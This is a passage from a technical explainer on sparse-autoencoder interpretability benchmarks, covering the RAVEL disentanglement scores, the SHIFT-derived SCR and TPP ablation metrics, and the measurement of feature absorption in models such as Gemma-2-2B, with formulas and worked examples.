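The third step needs the most explanation. Huang and colleagues had picked SAE latents with a linear classifier. Karvonen and colleagues instead learn the mask from the edits themselves, following Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. Each latent gets an adjustable number $m$, and the edited latents are

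$$h = \bigl(1 - \sigma(m/T)\bigr) \odot h_{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m/T) \odot h_{\text{Tokyo}},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The temperature $T$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.0001. A latent with $m = 2$ therefore starts as a blend, 88% Tokyo and 12% Paris, and ends as a full copy of Tokyo's value. A latent with $m = -2$ ends with Paris's value unchanged. The gradual start is necessary because gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice.

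Training runs for two epochs (passes through the data) on 7,000 examples. Half reward the model for giving Tokyo's value of the target attribute, and the other half for keeping Paris's value of another attribute.

SAEBench usually adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after an edit, but it doesn't in this evaluation. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding it made the edits less effective and often lowered the overall score by about 0.02. A likely reason is that the error still contains information about Paris, which counteracts the edit.

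### Cause, isolation and disentanglement

Huang and colleagues define three scores for an edit aimed at attribute $A$:

- Cause is the share of examples in which the model gives the other entity's value of $A$, such as "Japan" for the country of Paris.
- Isolation is the share of examples in which the model keeps the original value of another attribute, averaged over all the other attributes.
- Disentanglement is the average of the two, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$.

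Here is how four edits would score if each were meant to change only Paris's country by using Tokyo's latents. The example assumes the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly.

| Latents copied | Country | Continent | Language | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | France | Europe | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All | Japan | Asia | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One that mixes country and language | Japan | Europe | Japanese | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
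| Only country latents | Japan | Europe | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An edit that changes nothing gets a perfect isolation score and a cause score of zero. On isolation alone, it ties with the ideal edit and beats the edit that changed the country but also disturbed other facts. An SAE could get a high isolation score only because its mask copies very little. Huang and colleagues found that editing a larger share of the features generally raised cause and lowered isolation.

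Mixing doesn't always lower the isolation score, either. Training would copy the latent that mixes country and language, because copying it scores 0.75 and leaving it alone scores 0.5, and isolation would fall. But if the only latent for country also carried continent and language, copying it and leaving it alone would both score 0.5. Isolation could then be perfect or zero, depending on where training happened to settle.

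Sources disagree on the names of these scores. Karvonen and colleagues follow the original definition, in which disentanglement is the average of cause and isolation. An appendix to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* instead uses "disentangle" for leaving the other attribute unchanged and "isolation" for the combination. The appendix's own results show that these two labels are swapped. For one Gemma SAE, it reports a cause of 0.676, an isolation of 0.736 and a disentanglement of 0.706, which is the average of the first two. The scores in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also fit the original definition, with 0.698 and 0.736 averaging to 0.717.

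For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues also trained a supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), on the same task. DAS learns a rotation of the activation space so that some of the new axes carry the target attribute. They trained it together with a mask, for ten epochs instead of two, and it reached a disentanglement score of 0.87. This shows that Gemma's activations allow much cleaner edits than current SAEs provide. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, so an SAE at 0.71 is only a little over halfway from no edit to DAS.

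### Early results on Llama and GPT-2

The first SAE results on RAVEL were poor. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Llama2-7B. The SAEs' disentanglement scores were 48.6% on held-out entities and 46.8% on held-out prompts. The best supervised method, a version of DAS trained for both cause and isolation, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. Because the test mostly used facts that the model already got right, an edit that changed nothing would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the SAEs. The comparison disadvantaged the SAEs, however, because a classifier chose their latents, while the strongest methods were trained using the edits.

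Chaudhary and Geiger removed that disadvantage by training the same kind of mask for every method. They used GPT-2 small and only two attributes, country and continent. GPT-2 knows few such facts, so they gave it five worked examples in each prompt, and they kept only cities that it placed correctly and that are a single token long. That left 40 cities, or 1,600 ordered pairs for each attribute. They tested four public SAEs: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research trained to preserve the model's output. Individual neurons served as the baseline and DAS as the upper reference. The results at layer 1, in percent, were:

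| Method | Country edit: cause | Country edit: isolation | Continent edit: cause | Continent edit: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 37 | 52 |
| Apollo SAE, output loss only | 84 | 24 | 24 | 81 |
| Apollo SAE, output and later-layer loss | 86 | 33 | 32 | 82 |

DAS averaged about 95 across the cause and isolation scores, and neurons averaged a little over 70. The OpenAI SAE roughly matched the neurons, and the other three SAEs scored lower. Chaudhary and Geiger found the same pattern at the other layers they tested, although DAS's score fell after layer 7, as the model moved the information away from the city's token.

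The neuron baseline is weaker than its average score above 70 suggests. The mask copied 89% of the neurons to change the country and 12% to change the continent, which is close to the trivial edits of copying everything and copying nothing. If a little under half of the city pairs share a continent, copying everything gives the country edit a cause score near 100 and an isolation score in the high 40s. Copying nothing gives the continent edit a cause score in the high 40s and an isolation score near 100. The neurons and the OpenAI SAE both show this pattern, so neither seems to have separated country from continent much.

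Part of the other SAEs' loss came from reconstruction. With the Bloom SAE's reconstruction and no edit, GPT-2 gave the right country for only 56% of the layer-1 test prompts, compared with 95% for the OpenAI SAE. An SAE that loses a fact in reconstruction fails the isolation test on that fact regardless of the mask.

These SAEs are old and GPT-2 small is a weak model, so we can infer little about current SAEs from these scores. But supervised methods beat SAEs again a year later in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which compared methods for locating the variables that a model uses in a task. DAS did best, and SAE latents were no better than neurons.

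### What the scores reveal about mixed latents

RAVEL can detect a latent that mixes two tested attributes, provided the mask cannot select cleaner latents instead. It does so by changing the model's output, which is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy.

The SAEBench results partly fit this reading. Every other design beat the ReLU SAE on RAVEL, and Matryoshka SAEs did best at L0 between 40 and 200. Scores were highest at L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that stricter sparsity forces several concepts into each active latent, which agrees with what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in toy models. But reconstruction also improves as L0 rises, and better reconstruction helps keep other facts intact even if the latents are no purer.

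The language model can also cause a low score. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with every supervised method they tried, and so were latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. SAEBench's city test includes country and language, so an SAE with clean latents could still lose points there.

Heavily mixed latents can also score perfectly, because neither score depends on how many latents the mask copies. Suppose an SAE has three country latents, each pointing halfway between two countries: France and Japan, Japan and Brazil, and Brazil and France. A French city activates the first and third latents. The reconstruction then contains twice as much "France" as "Japan" or "Brazil", so the model can still pick the right country. A mask that copies all three latents transfers the country correctly every time. If language and continent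 have their own latents, cause and isolation are both 1, even though each country latent has a polysemanticity of 0.5. RAVEL tests whether the country latents are separate from the language latents, but not whether each country latent represents a single country.

Penalising large masks wouldn't solve this. An SAE with a clean latent for every country also needs a large mask, since the same mask has to work for all cities.

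In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real models while keeping some directions at or near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions, another froze the encoder directions, and a third required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These restricted SAEs scored 0.73 on RAVEL, and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

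In the third version, a latent whose starting direction is at right angles to every concept can reach a cosine of at most 0.6 with any of them, so it contributes at least 0.64 to polysemanticity. With more than 70,000 latents available, a mask can apparently still select a combination that changes the right fact. Shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions sharply lowers its score, so the test does respond to some kinds of damage. But shuffling also ruins the reconstruction, whereas the trainable parts of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs could adapt to the random parts.

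Another weakness is the score's narrow coverage. If a country latent also responds to computer code, questions about cities or Nobel laureates won't reveal it. The six tested attributes involve only a small part of an SAE with 65,000 latents, while $P$ averages over all the latents. This may help explain why isolation stayed near chance level when Mencattini and colleagues checked it against their trade-off. The SAEBench version is also tied to Gemma-2-2B, the language model for which its entities and prompts were chosen.

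Even for tested attributes, the isolation score depends only on the model's final answer. If copying a latent makes "Japanese" more likely as the language of Paris but "French" is still the most likely answer, the score stays perfect.

A successful edit doesn't show that the mask includes every latent that carries the attribute. Karvonen and colleagues note that changing a few important latents can alter the model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many. Setting latents to zero is a stricter test, because the concept disappears completely only if the researcher has found all the latents that represent it.

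## Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal

Two SAEBench metrics combine zero ablation with probes. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents for one class, and spurious correlation removal (SCR) ablates the latents for an unwanted cue. Both are based on SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person decides which latents to delete.

### Deleting an irrelevant cue by hand

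Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by reading gender alone. They then repaired it in four steps:

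1. They estimated how much each SAE latent contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data, and kept the 67 most influential latents.
2. They looked at the texts that activated each latent most and at the words it made the model more likely to predict. They judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
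3. They set those 55 latents to zero.
4. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

They tested the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
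| After ablating 55 latents | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| After ablating 55 neurons instead | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Marks and colleagues could not choose neurons by inspection, since essentially none were interpretable, so they used the balanced set to find the ones that mattered most for gender. This gave the neurons an advantage, but the latents still separated gender from profession much better.

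Bias in Bios is an easy test, however. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that ablating only 10 latents at the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but not yet processed it, gives 85.6%. Deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biased training texts gives 93.7% without an SAE. An SAE whose latents detect only particular words could therefore do well on this test.

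### Ranking the latents

Inspecting latents by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced this step with a formula. They train a probe with weights $P$ to detect a concept $c$ in the model's activations, and give each latent $a$ the attribution score

$$I(a, c) = (d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}}),$$

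where $d_a$ is the latent's decoder direction, $\bar{a}_{\text{pos}}$ is its mean activation on texts with the concept, and $\bar{a}_{\text{neg}}$ is its mean activation on texts without it. The first factor is the amount by which one unit of the latent's activation raises the probe's output. The second is how much more active the latent is when the concept is present.

Suppose a latent has $d_a \cdot P = 0.5$ and a mean activation of 3.0 on French texts and 0.2 on others. Its score for "French" is 0.5 × (3.0 − 0.2) = 1.4. Another latent has $d_a \cdot P = 0.9$ but is almost equally active on both groups, with means of 2.0 and 1.9, so its score is only 0.09.

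Because the probe and the decoder are both linear, each attribution score is one latent's contribution to the difference in the probe's average output between reconstructions of texts with the concept and those of texts without it. The probe's output on a reconstruction is a constant plus the sum of every latent's activation times $d_a \cdot P$. The constant cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so the difference equals the sum of all the attribution scores.

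Both metrics then ablate the $N$ latents with the highest scores. SAEBench adds the reconstruction error back, so the edited activation is

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} h_i d_i ,$$

where $L$ is the set of chosen latents. The latents outside $L$ do not appear in this equation, which means that an SAE can reconstruct activations badly and still score well, provided the chosen latents carry the right information.

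SCR and TPP scores depend heavily on the decoder directions of the chosen latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent kept its activations but wrote another latent's direction. With $N = 10$, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, while accuracy at predicting concepts from five latents did not change. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes this as the difference between reading a concept and removing it.

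### How SCR works

SCR keeps SHIFT's biased classifier but chooses the latents automatically:

1. Train a probe on a biased set, such as male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a second probe to detect the unwanted cue, here gender, and rank the latents by the absolute value of their attribution to it.
3. Ablate the top $N$ latents and run the biased probe on a balanced set, without retraining it.
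4. Compare its accuracy with that of an oracle, a probe trained directly on the wanted concept.

The score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

with $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ for the biased probe's accuracy on either side of the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ for the oracle's. If the accuracy is 0.60 before and 0.74 after, and the oracle reaches 0.95, the score is 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40. Ablation has recovered 40% of the accuracy that the bias cost. If ablation had instead lowered the accuracy to 0.53, the score would be −0.20. On the same scale, the SHIFT experiment of Marks and colleagues reached 0.86 before further training, and their neurons reached 0.44.

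The second probe needs labels for the unwanted cue, but SHIFT did not need these labels. SCR therefore measures how well an SAE isolates a cue that researchers already know about, not whether they could have discovered it by reading the latents.

The test works only if the biased probe uses both profession and gender. On a balanced set, the two labels agree for half the texts and disagree for the other half. When they disagree, the probe's answer can match only one of them, so its accuracies on the two labels add up to at most 1.5. If the probe already predicts the wanted label almost perfectly, its accuracy on the other is close to 0.5, and ablation can barely improve the probe.

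Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that probes on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender and those on Gemma-2-2B mostly on profession. They therefore treated profession as the unwanted cue on Gemma. For professors and nurses, the best SAE raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83%, while profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. They also had to reduce the batch size because the Gemma probe learned almost nothing about gender with large batches, so the score depends on such training details as well as on the SAE.

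SAEBench averages SCR over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the product categories, the unwanted cue is whether the review is positive or negative.

### How TPP works

TPP works on many more datasets than SCR because it needs only one label with several classes, while SCR needs texts with two labels each. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five product categories. For each class, the researcher trains a probe to distinguish its texts from a random mix of the others. Then, for each class in turn, the researcher ablates the top $N$ latents and measures every probe's accuracy. TPP ranks latents by signed attribution instead of absolute value, to pick those that raise the probe's score for the class.

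Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of probe $j$ before ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$. The score is the mean drop on the targeted probe minus the mean drop on the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) .$$

Here is a made-up example with three classes, in which each entry is a drop in accuracy:

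| Latents ablated | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Architect | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Dentist | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The targeted drops of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15 average 0.15. The six other drops average 0.03, so TPP is 0.12.

The formula printed in the 2024 paper has maxima in place of the means. It also subtracts the accuracy before ablation from the accuracy after it, so every drop is negative. Taken literally, it selects the smallest drop in each group and gives −0.10 − (−0.01) = −0.09 in the example. Karvonen and colleagues print means in SAEBench but keep the reversed sign, which would give −0.12. Published TPP scores are positive, so the actual calculation presumably counts drops as positive, as in the formula above.

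Unlike SCR, TPP is not normalised. If half of a probe's test texts belong to its class, completely removing the concept lowers the probe's accuracy from, say, 0.95 to about 0.5. The highest possible TPP score is then about 0.45, so a TPP of 0.40 is close to perfect, whereas an SCR of 0.40 is less than halfway to a perfect score.

The lack of normalisation also makes scores hard to compare across language models. In SAEBench, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B had higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. But a lower starting accuracy also leaves less room for accuracy to drop, so it doesn't explain the higher scores by itself. Perhaps those probes classify many examples correctly by only small margins, so a small edit is enough to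 change their predictions.

### The original validation

Karvonen, Rager, Marks and Nanda checked both metrics in 2024 on SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating up to 50 latents. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on 200 million tokens and compared them with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google.

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored higher than ReLU SAEs on both metrics. Scores also rose on average during training. After 10% of training, the SAEs had reached 85% of their final score on SCR, which was earlier called the automated SHIFT test. On TPP, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had reached 80% of their final score by then, while ReLU SAEs took 31% of training to do so. SCR scores peaked at L0 values between 20 and 100, but the best L0 for TPP was quite different.

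In a separate test on Pythia-70M, one TopK SAE raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%. A set of ReLU SAEs spread over many parts of the model, as in the original SHIFT experiment, reached 88%.

The separation between SAE designs is weaker evidence than it looks, because Karvonen and colleagues chose $N$ by raising it until the SAEs' scores differed significantly. The rise in scores during training is a basic sanity check, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* later found scores that fell during training, considerable noise and an unreliable link to known features.

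The 2024 team also tested whether the automatic ranking could replace human judgement. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, the five texts that most activated each selected latent and the five tokens that the latent most promoted. The model rated the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4, and the team used these ratings to filter the latents before ablation. Scores with and without the filter correlated at 0.88 for TPP and 0.81 for SHIFT. SAEBench therefore leaves the filter out, which makes the metrics quick to compute. On one consumer graphics card, TPP takes about two minutes per SAE and SCR about six.

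These correlations don't show that the selected latents are monosemantic. Karvonen and colleagues found that the model often missed real relations, so they counted any rating of 1 or more as related. By their rubric, a latent gets a 1 if none of its texts is directly about the concept but a few tokens are distantly related to it. A latent that responds mainly to something else can therefore count as related to the concept.

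The filter did matter in one case, a randomly initialised ReLU SAE that did fairly well on TPP without it. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's density, since about 9,000 latents were active at once in a model with only 2,304 dimensions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* later found that a random SAE with an L0 of about 125 scored close to zero on both metrics without any filter, which fits this explanation.

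### What happens to mixed latents

Whether TPP detects a mixed latent depends on what it mixes. The table shows four ways in which an SAE could represent accountants:

| Latents for "accountant" | Polysemantic? | Effect on TPP |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for accountants only | No | High score |
| One latent for accountants and computer code | Yes | None, because no probe tests for code |
| One latent for accountants and architects | Yes | Lower score, because both probes lose accuracy |
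| A hundred pure latents for different kinds of accounting text | No | Low score if $N$ is small, because most of the concept survives |

SCR likewise doesn't penalize a latent for mixing in an untested concept. But ablating a latent that mixes gender with profession also removes information about the concept the probe should use, so accuracy rises less or even falls.

The penalty for mixing two tested classes is also small. Suppose ablating each class's latents lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 0.40 and doesn't affect the other probes, so TPP is 0.40. If accountants and architects instead share a latent, and ablating it lowers the accuracy of both probes by 0.40, then two of the 20 off-target drops among five classes are 0.40 and the rest are zero. The mean off-target drop is 0.04, and TPP is 0.36. Completely merging two of the five classes therefore lowers the score by a tenth.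 If the formula used the largest drop in each group instead of the mean, the score would be 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. Using means makes TPP less sensitive to a single bad merger, though probably also less sensitive to chance variation in a single probe.

The ranking can also miss latents that mix professions. A latent that is equally active for accountants and architects but inactive for the other three professions is active on a quarter of the texts without accountants. This lowers its attribution, so latents more specific to accountants may replace it in the top $N$. A latent that is equally active for all five professions has an attribution of zero, so it will not enter the top $N$ while enough latents have positive scores.

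Karvonen and colleagues describe both metrics as tests of completeness (whether a few latents capture the whole concept) and isolation (whether different concepts use different latents). SCR is a loose test of completeness, because accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold the probe's output falls. Suppose a biased probe adds or subtracts 2 for gender and 1 for profession, and predicts profession from the sign of the total. It is right only when the two agree, which is half of a balanced set. Removing 40% of the gender signal leaves 1.2, which still outweighs profession, so SCR is 0. Removing 60% leaves 0.8, so the probe is always right and SCR is 1, although 40% of the gender signal remains. Real texts vary in how strongly they express each cue, so the score would change more gradually, but it can still reach its maximum before the gender signal is gone.

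Like the isolation score, both metrics test only a small fraction of an SAE's latents. With $N = 20$ and ten classes, TPP ablates at most 200 latents, or 0.3% of an SAE with 65,000.

Because SCR and TPP test different pairs of concepts, a change in an SAE's latents can affect one score but not the other. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, 2026) trained Pythia-160M for five generations on text generated by its previous version, and compared it with a copy trained on real text. They also adapted the SAEs to each new version. In the fifth generation, the model trained on its own output had worse SCR for most values of $N$, whereas the difference in TPP between the two models stayed near zero or changed sign.

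### Why the choice of *N* matters

The score depends mainly on how much of a concept the top few latents carry when $N$ is small. When $N$ is large, ablating them removes even a concept spread across many latents, so the score depends more on what else is removed with it.

The difference can reverse a ranking, as in a made-up example with two SAEs in which every class behaves alike. In the first SAE, each class has one latent that also carries part of another tested class. Ablating it lowers the targeted probe's accuracy by 0.40 and that of the other probes by 0.10 on average. In the second, each class is spread evenly over 100 pure latents, and ablating 20 of them lowers the targeted probe's accuracy by only 0.05.

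| SAE | TPP at *N* = 20 | TPP at *N* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed latent per class | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A hundred pure latents per class | 0.05 | 0.40 |

(The example assumes that any further latents ablated in the first SAE have no effect.) At $N = 20$, the SAE with mixed latents scores six times as high as the one with pure latents. The score at small $N$ therefore doesn't show whether latents are monosemantic or polysemantic.

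Scores on real SAEs vary widely with $N$. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports these averages for two Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| *N* | TPP, 16k latents | TPP, 65k latents | SCR, 16k latents | SCR, 65k latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 0.045 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
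| 100 | 0.220 | 0.157 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

At $N = 20$, TPP is still far below its ceiling, probably because most of each concept remains after ablation. It keeps rising up to 500 latents, about four times as many as the 16k SAE activates on a typical token. SCR peaks earlier and then declines, likely because the latents most specific to the unwanted cue are ablated first, and the later ones also carry information about the wanted concept. The wider SAE's SCR peaks at a larger $N$, as one would expect if that SAE divides the cue among more latents, though the two SAEs may differ in other ways.

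SAEBench reports results mainly at $N = 20$, because a person could realistically inspect that many latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that the differences between SAE designs were similar for $N$ from 5 to 50 but did not hold at 500. This consistency supports comparing designs at small $N$, but it doesn't show whether a low-scoring design mixes concepts or spreads them across latents.

Karvonen and colleagues found that, for most designs, SCR at a fixed $N$ got worse as the number of latents increased from 4k to 65k. Matryoshka SAEs were the main exception and generally improved, although the low-scoring ReLU SAEs also improved between 16k and 65k. Among Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, both SCR and TPP fell with width.

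Karvonen and colleagues found worse scores at larger widths even when they varied $N$, so the fact that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider SAE may not fully explain the result. They suspect feature splitting and feature absorption. Splitting divides a concept among more latents than the ablation removes. In absorption, a more specific latent takes over some cases of the concept from the general latent, so ablating the general latent leaves the concept in place in those cases.

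## Feature absorption and its measurement

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named feature absorption and proposed the first metric for it. In the paper's main example, a latent that seems to stand for "starts with S" fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short".

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption arises when one concept implies another. The token "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with a clean latent for each concept has to activate both on that token. It can activate only the "short" latent instead by adding the "starts with S" direction to that latent's decoder direction and leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on that token.

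Write $s$ for the direction of "starts with S" and $t$ for whatever else the model represents about "short". Ignoring all other concepts, the two solutions compare as follows:

| Token | Activation | Clean latents: active | Clean latents: reconstruction | With absorption: active | With absorption: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | $0$ | 0 | $0$ | 0 | $0$ |
| "sun" | $s$ | 1 | $s$ | 1 | $s$ |
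| "short" | $s + t$ | 2 | $s + t$ | 1 | $s + t$ |

Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but absorption uses one fewer latent on "short". In a toy model by Chanin and colleagues, the general concept is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, so absorption lowers the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that a smooth path leads from the clean solution to the absorbing one. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and take $s$ and $t$ to be at right angles and of length one. The general latent has encoder direction $s - \delta t$ and decoder direction $s$. The specific latent has encoder direction $t$ and decoder direction $t + \delta s$. On "short", the general latent then fires at $1 - \delta$ and the specific one at 1, and the reconstruction is

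$$(1 - \delta)\,s + (t + \delta s) = s + t$$

for every $\delta$. The sum of the latent values falls steadily from 2 to 1, so a penalty on that sum pushes training towards absorption.

The proof allows the specific latent's decoder direction to grow longer than one, but most SAEs fix its length at one. The latent then has to fire at $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ to compensate. The sum falls only to about 1.41, but it still decreases steadily as $\delta$ grows, so the conclusion holds.

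Partial absorption has no benefit for SAEs that limit L0 directly, because both latents remain active until $\delta$ reaches 1. Chanin and colleagues nevertheless found clear absorption in a BatchTopK toy model. Full absorption turns off one of the two latents, so another latent can be active in its place and reduce the reconstruction error.

Their basic toy model had four concepts, with directions at right angles to each other, and an SAE with four latents. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific concept appeared only alongside a more general one, the general concept's latent kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present. The specific concept's latent had a decoder direction that became a sum of the two concepts' directions. The SAE still recovered the other two concepts perfectly.

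Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general one at 0.22 on an input where both concepts had strength 1. The specific latent supplied about 0.78 of the general concept, and the general latent supplied the rest. When the general concept's strength was 0.75, the general latent did not fire. Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. When the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 on inputs with both concepts.

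### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a spelling task, because the correct label for every token is known. They gave the model a few example words, each followed by its first letter, and then a new word whose first letter it had to predict. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the new word's token, using 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing.

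Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 65k latents. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the tokens it fires on that start with the letter) and recall (the share of the tokens starting with the letter that it fires on). No SAE matched the probes. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

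In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 had an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S". It did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

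Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used that contribution. They ablated one latent at a time and measured the change in the difference between the correct letter's logit (the model's raw score for it) and the average logit of the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it, the large effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent was supplying the first letter.

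### Feature splitting and the ablation-based metric

A latent can also miss cases because of feature splitting, where a concept with one latent in a narrow SAE has several in a wider one. In one layer-0 SAE, latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on those starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, since a researcher can still find and name both latents. The exceptions that absorption creates are harder to anticipate.

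An absorption metric therefore has to identify split latents first. Chanin and colleagues train a probe on the most relevant latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split and include it among the letter's main latents. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. *Tree SAE* (2026) keeps the 0.03 rule but counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. Without this minimum, the most relevant latent counts as a main latent even if it detects the letter poorly.

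The ablation-based metric then has four steps:

1. Find the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200, use a random sample of 200 to estimate the total.
2. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on the model's answer. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path, approximates this without a separate run for every latent.
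3. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0.
4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and those with a lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. Changing the width or L0 did not eliminate absorption.

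These rates are probably too low. The metric misses cases where several latents share the absorbed concept and cases where a main latent still fires weakly, as in the toy example, where it fires at 0.22. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the first letter from the word's token to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents at the word's token has little effect.

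### SAEBench's projection-based metric

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues suggested replacing ablation with a measure of how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. Karvonen and colleagues used this approach in SAEBench, and the metric could then be applied at every layer. They also wanted to count partial and shared absorption, because they had found by inspection that most cases in some SAEs involved one or both.

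Let $p$ be the probe's direction, with length one. The projection of an activation $x$ onto the probe is $x \cdot p$, and a latent with value $h_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $h_i\, d_i \cdot p$ to the reconstruction's projection. The metric works as follows:

1. Train a probe for each letter and choose its main latents with the 0.03 rule, considering up to ten.
2. Take the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents on each token.
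3. Give the token a score of 0 unless $M$ is less than $x \cdot p$, meaning that the main latents don't account for the whole letter signal.
4. Let $B$ be the total contribution of the absorbing latents, which are other latents that contribute positively. Three thresholds can restrict this step: a minimum cosine similarity between an absorbing latent and the probe, a maximum number of absorbing latents, and a minimum for $B$ as a share of $x \cdot p$.
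5. If the token meets the conditions, its score is

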